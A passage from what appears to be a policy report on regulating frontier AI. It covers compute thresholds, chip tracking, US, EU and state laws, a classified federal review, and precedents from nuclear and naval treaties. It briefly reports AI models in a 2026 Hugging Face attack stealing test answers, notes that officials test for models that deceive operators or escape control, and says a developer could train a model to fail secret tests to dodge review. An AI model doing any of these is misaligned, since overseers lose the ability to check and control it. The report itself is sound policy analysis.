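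*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs might no longer be physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

Rahman's main proposal is to track chips. Distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which a good registry would make hard to obtain. Rahman also recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters and setting up whistleblower programmes. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help, because most traffic is encrypted and an operator could disguise its pattern. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that regulators would struggle to spot a training run divided among several cloud companies unless those companies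 shared information.

### Easy checking or wide coverage

MIRI concedes that inspectors would notice a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's site descriptions with the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^15 useful operations per second.

| H100 equivalents | Power before cooling | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Run possible in 116 days (FLOP) |
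|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10^24 |

Compliance would be easier to check with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP than with one of 10^25, because inspectors could concentrate on sites visible from space instead of having to find clusters that look like thousands of ordinary businesses. Parshall's inspection figures support this, since a larger secret run needs more hidden clusters and gives inspectors more chances to find one.

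A high threshold is easier to enforce partly because it covers fewer training runs, and the runs below it become more capable every year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer that now needs 100,000 chips for 116 days would need about 11,000 chips for the same period two years from now, and about 1,200 four years from now. A regulator that lowered its threshold to match would, in little more than two years, reach the limit of what satellites reliably detect.

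Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known ones would remain more effective, because inspectors can do both chip by chip, whatever the size of the cluster. A government that expects to lower its threshold later therefore has reason to start a chip registry before it loses track of more chips.

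### Trade secrets, military secrets and privacy

A company may object that inspectors could leak its models, data or methods. Even a power sensor can reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of neural networks. A slow meter for a whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip, but it also gives inspectors less evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the monitoring devices beforehand, and that secure computers analyse the readings without showing them to the inspectors.

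Governments have more to lose from checks. The UN board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information, and that some states may regard checks as interference in their domestic affairs. Confidential computing would help, but the board doubts that it is secure against everything a state could do. The board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Exempting military sites would be simpler, but a state could then carry out a secret training run above the threshold at a single large exempt site.

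Rival states can watch each other's territory by satellite without permission, but they need each other's cooperation to use electricity records or visit a site. A method that works well for a domestic licence may therefore be useless between states until they agree to it.

Privacy is a concern mainly with electricity data. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used unusual amounts of power, to help find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. A search for AI clusters could leave out homes, because even 16 H100s use far more power than a household. Parshall adds that US law protects businesses less than homes from searches.

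The power to monitor chips could also be used to control people who depend on them. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large uses of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware, such as switching chips off. Requiring joint approval would make abuse harder, but it would also let one party protect a cheat by withholding its approval.

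## Experience with compute thresholds and model review in law

Lawmakers began writing compute thresholds into law long before anyone could verify training runs with the methods researchers now propose. Since 2023, the US federal government, the EU and three US states have imposed duties based on training compute, mostly to report or publish information. One US rule required a licence, but only for exports, and the government dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

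| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the government | None in the order itself | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US) | 10^26 FLOP, closed models only | Get a licence before exporting a model's parameters | Export-control penalties | Issued January 2025, dropped May 2025 |
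| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training costs | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for a repeat | Vetoed September 2024 |
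| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, $3 million for a repeat | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
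| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to New York's | Similar to SB 53, plus outside audits from 2028 | Civil penalties | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| S. 2938 (US Senate bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing before releasing a model | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025, not passed |

None of these rules requires a developer to ask permission before starting a training run. The AI Diffusion Rule required a true licence, which the Commerce Department could refuse, but the rule controlled only where a company could send a finished model. SB 1047 would have banned some releases and left the developer to judge which ones.

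### What a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has caught

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first of these rules, and its training threshold may have applied to almost no training runs. The earliest model above 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Some developers may have reported runs still under way. The order also covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, so the cluster rule probably applied to a company before the training rule did.

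The order is no longer in force, but all the later US rules in the table use its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has adjusted it for better training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 now takes about 4 × 10^24. Even GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, probably used less training compute than the US threshold.

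A fixed threshold also reaches more developers as chips get cheaper, so state legislators added a revenue test. New York's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which in practice means a handful such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, found that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds. The revenue test keeps the number of regulated companies small for longer than a compute threshold alone would. But it exempts a well-funded laboratory that has no products yet, even if its training runs are as large as the leaders'.

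### From SB 1047 to publishing safety plans

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have held developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because of its threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment describes the same worry about models that reach concerning capabilities through more efficient training.

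Newsom's objection was sound, but the law he signed a year later has the same gap. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires much less of the companies above it. They must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). The law does count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by shifting compute to later stages of training.

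New York and Illinois followed, and KPMG suggests that the three laws could together become a de facto national standard. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Illinois went furthest by requiring outside audits. OpenAI had opposed similar efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which speaks for start-ups, adds that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them.

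The federal government has tried to restrict state AI laws. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* notes that a proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws would probably have blocked any new version of SB 1047. After the Senate rejected the ban, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which threatens to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* found that Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, while the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois survived.

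The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. Only California's was in force, and it did not require OpenAI to get permission for the experiment. OpenAI disclosed the attack, though the law may not have required a report, because its definition of a loss-of-control incident involves death or injury and the models had stolen test answers.

In September, the laws' main authors asked companies for a pacing agreement. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office, the agreement would go further than any of the three laws and would be independently verified.

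### How large the fines are

Fines would differ greatly from one rule to another for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Training that model would cost about $1.4 billion at 2024 rental prices.

| Rule | Fine in this example |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | At most $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | At most $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At most $140 million, or $420 million for a repeat |
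| AI Act | At most $600 million |
| S. 2938 (bill) | At least $365 million for a year's violation |

California's maximum fine of $1 million is what this developer would spend on about two and a half hours of training. That may be enough to enforce a duty to publish a document, because complying costs little and breaking the rule embarrasses the company. It would not be enough to enforce a licence requirement. If the developer's chips stood idle during a 60-day wait for approval, the delay would cost about $600 million, so a company that expected a $1 million fine for starting early would start early. Only the European fine is comparable to the cost of the delay, and it would deter the developer only if the developer were certain that the regulator would find out. A licensing regulator would therefore also need the power to stop the training run.

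### The lower European threshold

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers more companies, at least a dozen by mid-2025. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It does not need approval before training or releasing the model.

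The Commission can also apply the same duties to a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. This could correct the main fault of a compute threshold, which is that it misses efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But the Commission has to notice such a model first, and by then the developer has usually released it.

For the first year, the developers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them, demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission had not announced a fine by early December, so it is too soon to know whether the threat of fines changes how companies train their models.

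These powers make the AI Act stronger than a duty to notify. A regulator that can withdraw a model after release has much of the power of one that can refuse to approve it beforehand, as long as withdrawal works. It works when customers use the model over the internet, but once a developer has published the parameters, people can keep their copies whatever the Commission orders.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than amending the law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. Erben and colleagues recommended adjusting the threshold to track the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission appears to have left it at 10^25 so far.

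### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

The developer would have to hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy needed for the programme, which could include the model's parameters, code and training data. The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by experts to break the model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The department would look for signs that the model deceives its operators or escapes their control, or that a foreign adversary could use it as a weapon.

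The bill requires the developer to take part in testing, but it sets no passing standard and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a release because of the results. A company could therefore receive an alarming report and deploy the model the next day. This makes the bill weaker than a licence, although officials would at least have advance warning. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. A company might argue that it could release its model before they finished because it was already taking part, while an unfriendly Secretary might keep asking for more material.

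The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to a system, including by publishing its parameters, so a company could use a model internally without deploying it. The duty to take part in the programme is wider than the ban on deployment, because it applies to developers who take steps to start a training run. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could claim that an unfinished run was not yet covered.

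Updating the threshold would be slow. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. This protects companies from a sudden change, but it also means 10^26 will likely go out of date, as it has in the state laws.

The bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sequence answers the complaint that no regulator yet knows how to judge a licence application, because officials would gain experience with tests before they could reject one. However, the process would take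 at least a year, during which the largest training runs may grow about fivefold.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing the recent hacking by AI agents and writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

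### The bills that senators blocked

Two other AI bills failed on the Senate floor that month. Both sponsors asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can stop by objecting. In mid-September the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which the press called a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

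The bill that failed on 29 September was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, from the Democrats Mark Warner and Brian Schatz. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that it would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Warner introduced it on 24 September and did not expect it to pass. Warner's office said that the Republican Ted Cruz had objected, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported two days later. One objection does not show how the other 99 senators would have voted, but Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had referred S. 2938.

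Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of senators had been negotiating something closer to a licence. Their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes obstacles in both parties, with populist Republicans such as Hawley unwilling to give AI companies anything like a win and many Democrats preferring to wait until after the election.

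The override of state laws was another difficulty. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. A company that wants one national rule instead of many would oppose leaving states that freedom, so a deal would probably have to give the federal government more power and the states less.

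Other members of Congress proposed a wide range of rules in 2026:

- Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).
- Ro Khanna published a plan to certify new models, with criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Semafor.
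- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous model (Representative Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).
- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).
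- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Obernolte and Trahan's bill grew out of a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text from Representative Trahan's office, treats a model's escape from its developer's control as one of the risks to guard against. None of these proposals creates a licence for training above a compute threshold, an idea Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

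### Review by classified test

While Congress argued, the Trump administration set up its own review, using a classified benchmark of cyber skills instead of a compute threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model that scores high enough is a "covered frontier model", and its developer may voluntarily give the government access for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before the planned release, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

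Events soon made the word "voluntary" look doubtful. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive. This directive probably made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, since Nolan attributes their absence to export controls. Such controls can restrict a model inside the US as well as abroad, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

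On 4 August, five Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and cited the June directive, according to Fortune (2026). They also called the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security opaque (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

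The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework existed but did not describe its contents. Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

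Open-weight developers have particular reason to want to see the framework. They cannot change a model's safeguards after publishing it, so the review before release is the only one that matters, and without the framework outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold such models to a stricter standard. Other rules are clearer about open-weight models. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted them, S. 2938 counts publishing the parameters as deployment, and the AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to open and closed models alike. A voluntary American review also does little about Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, whose developers have no reason to submit them.

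On 13 October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and lists unresolved questions, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Responsibility was also shifting, and by October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chaired a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to urge the White House to take a coordinated approach (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

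The description "de facto licensing" is fair in one respect. A company that has watched officials hold back models from two of its leading competitors knows that refusing a voluntary review could hurt its business. If it waits until officials are satisfied before every release, it behaves like an applicant for a licence. But the system lacks protections an applicant would normally get, such as a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. And unlike a training licence, a review 30 days before release comes after the company has trained the model, and probably after its staff have begun using it.

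Senator Warner had proposed in July to make part of this review compulsory. His Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the parameters at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block the release or demand changes. King & Spalding describe this as a compulsory checkpoint that stops short of formal licensing. The bill covers models based on their capabilities, not their training compute. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) also defines a safety incident broadly, as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment.

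### A public number or official discretion

The two approaches have failed in different ways so far. The public threshold of 10^26 FLOP has applied to companies predictably but has missed capable models. The classified test may catch those models, but nobody outside the government can check whether it does, or whether officials apply it equally.

| | Public compute threshold | Classified test with official discretion |
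|---|---|---|
| When a developer knows that the rule applies | Before training | After testing, unless officials say earlier |
| A dangerous model trained with little compute | Missed | Found, if the developer submits it |
| Changing the standard | Needs a new law or a formal procedure | Officials can do it at once and in secret |
| Favouritism | Easy for outsiders to spot | Hard to spot |
| A dangerous model kept inside the company | Covered, if the law applies from training | Missed by a review tied to release |

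The administration could publish the deadlines, the grounds for delaying a release and the way to appeal while keeping the questions in its test of hacking skills secret. There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them and avoid review, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses the United States worries about most.

Discretion has the advantage of speed over the state laws. Officials restricted two leading companies' models within weeks of the June order, while the US threshold has stayed the same for three years, and under S. 2938 changing it would take another act of Congress. Speed would help a government respond to a sudden jump in AI ability, but it would also help a government punish a company for its politics. Under both the export-control directive and the secret framework, outsiders have little way to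 tell which is happening.

S. 2938 would combine the approaches by using a public compute threshold to decide who must take part and classified tests to examine the models. A company would know its obligations before it spent money on training, and officials could change the tests as new dangers appeared. The bill would still not cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Congress could let officials designate a smaller model by name, as the Commission can, provided that they had to publish their reasons.

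## Lessons from arms control and other treaties

A limit that also bound Chinese developers would require an agreement between governments. Governments have previously agreed to numerical limits on a few large, expensive things, and the closest precedents for a compute threshold are limits on the size of nuclear tests and the weight of warships. Nuclear inspections, the usual model in writing about AI, are less similar to a compute threshold.

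### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974, US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield (explosive force) above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests everywhere except underground.

The Soviet Union was publicly calling for a ban on all tests. Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the United States resisted because it doubted it could verify a full ban and wanted to be sure its stockpile remained reliable. A threshold avoided both problems and required the two militaries to give up little. Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both countries had essentially finished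 developing their most powerful warheads. Both leaders also wanted an agreement to sign at their summit that summer.

Accounts differ on how the limit came to be 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms-control agency recommended 75 and Nixon proposed 100, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Timerbaev heard from an American official that the US military had wanted 600 and that the foreign ministers had settled on 200 before Nixon proposed 150. In both accounts, the number was a compromise with the military. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 just as readily.

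The limit still had some effect, since the Soviet Union had carried out 18 tests above it between 1969 and 1973 and the United States seven. But it did not apply until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield. A licensing law that took effect years after it passed would give AI developers a similar chance to train models above the threshold without a license.

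The limit also mattered less over time because more accurate missiles needed less powerful warheads, and designers got better at predicting the yield of a large explosion from smaller ones.

### A measuring error and an accusation of cheating

Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but in 1976 both promised to respect the limit. The United States checked Soviet tests from abroad by recording the seismic waves they produced. Van der Vink and Paine give the general formula:

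M = A + B log(q) + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from tests of known yield. Most of those tests took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmitted waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The error could be large, as when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

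American scientists knew they had to correct for this. But in 1977 an official panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Some tests therefore appeared to break the limit, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology.

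Random error added to the confusion. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that this uncertainty left room for cheating, but a country that cheated could not control the direction of the error. A 200-kiloton test would have had about a one in five chance of measuring 150 or less, and three such tests would have had less than a 1% chance of all doing so.

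A single high reading would not have proved cheating, because about half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would measure above it, so analysts had to look at the whole record. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above the limit, as did a similar number of American tests when analysts used the same methods. Both records were consistent with compliance, though Ifft notes that nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit. The negotiators had foreseen the problem and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

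An AI inspectorate would need a similar allowance. If honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, a legal run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP could appear to exceed a threshold of 10^27.

The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides were to exchange the yields of past tests at each site, which would have corrected the formula, only after both had ratified the treaty. American senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. So for years both countries kept to the limit without the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

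The settlement came after Mikhail Gorbachev opened Soviet test sites to American inspectors. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. In 1988 each country measured one of the other's tests this way. New rules then allowed such measurements for any test above 50 kilotons, inspections for those above 35, and the use of three seismic stations in the other country. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

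The cable was not clearly better than seismology. It measured the American test of 1988 at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. The Office of Technology Assessment thought well-calibrated seismic stations could be about as accurate as the cable. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration preferred the cable partly to delay a complete ban, which the cable could not verify because it cannot detect secret tests. Van der Vink also directed the Office's study, so the two sources are not independent. The joint measurements still gave both governments enough confidence to ratify.

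Inspections began at about a quarter of the permitted yield, which left a margin for error. For an AI threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent starting point would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The negotiators also had to deal with civilian nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used to put out oil-well fires and create underground storage. Nobody could reliably distinguish these from weapons tests, so the negotiators ignored intent and classified each explosion by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. A separate treaty limited each peaceful explosion to the same 150 kilotons and let observers attend the largest projects. An AI agreement could likewise apply one threshold to every training run, whether the developer said the model was for medicine or cyberwarfare.

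### The tonnage limits on warships

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal total tonnage, Japan 60% as much, and France and Italy about a third as much each. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) lists further limits, including a maximum of 35,000 tons per capital ship and a ten-year pause in building new ones.

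All five signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty wanted to save money. Costlow (2022) writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that Japanese and British leaders also knew they could not match American shipbuilding. Japan's navy minister thought an unequal ratio would at least hold the Americans back. The United States also promised Japan not to fortify certain Pacific islands, which made it much harder for the US Navy to operate near Japan.

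The treaty limited the number and size of capital ships, and the governments scrapped ships, including some still under construction. Competition moved to the kinds of ships the treaty did not limit, which included submarines. The definition of a capital ship began above 10,000 tons, according to a copy of the treaty at the National Library of New Zealand, so navies built powerful cruisers of about 10,000 tons, which the treaty allowed in any number. Japan intended its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships.

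Even a ship's weight needed a careful definition. The treaty counted "standard" displacement, which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, explains that no real ship was ever in this condition, but that the definition allowed a fairer comparison between navies that needed different amounts of fuel. Negotiators of an AI threshold would face a similar choice about whether to count fine-tuning.

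Some governments cheated. Italy misreported its ships' tonnage, according to Legion Magazine, and Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violations. The treaty provided no inspectors to check tonnage. According to Navy General Board, a naval-history site, only Britain, France and the United States felt bound by the limits by the mid-1930s.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, also helped to create the aircraft carriers that replaced them. Each country could convert two capital ships into carriers, which encouraged navies to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty. Two of Japan's converted ships, the Akagi and the Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A limit on large training runs could similarly push money into whatever makes large runs less important.

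A 1930 treaty extended the limits to smaller warships, but with many exceptions. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval leaders had always resented their country's inferior ratio, even though Japan benefited from the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the 1922 limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Costlow argues that the naval treaties left Britain and the United States slow to rearm, which gave Japan a reason to attack before they caught up. But Congress often declined to pay even for ships the treaties allowed, so the treaties only partly explain the delay. Costlow argues more convincingly that the 1922 limits reflected what governments already wanted. The three main naval powers were cutting their budgets anyway, and the system failed once Japan no longer wanted it.

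Two years' notice of withdrawal suited a treaty on battleships, which took several years to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If members had to give longer notice, they might not be able to respond in time if an outsider began to catch up.

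### Nuclear safeguards and the "significant quantity"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has about 190 members. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members give up the right to such weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

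The inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material as it moves through each plant. They also visit sites, install cameras, take samples to look for traces of undeclared work and study satellite images. The agency decides how closely to watch by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much material before a state could turn it into a weapon.

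A significant quantity is the size of loss that inspectors must be able to detect. It is not a threshold for permission, and states must declare much smaller amounts too. An AI agreement could use 10^27 FLOP in the same way, as the size of secret run that inspectors must be able to detect, while developers also reported smaller runs.

Accounting alone is not precise enough at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals. A power meter at a large AI cluster has the same weakness, because a small percentage error can be a large amount of electricity.

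The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so the nuclear threshold lasts much longer than one for AI. By one of the lower estimates, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, it would drop from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams in four years.

The system has failed in several ways:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them.
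- Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited. They were checking declared material, and discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.
- North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. The agency also cannot use force against states that break the rules. It can report them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

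Despite these failures, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspections probably helped, but many countries also had allies to protect them or little interest in building a bomb.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of a leader

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control them. An international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

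Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and reports two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe blame a wider set of causes, including growing Cold War hostility, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

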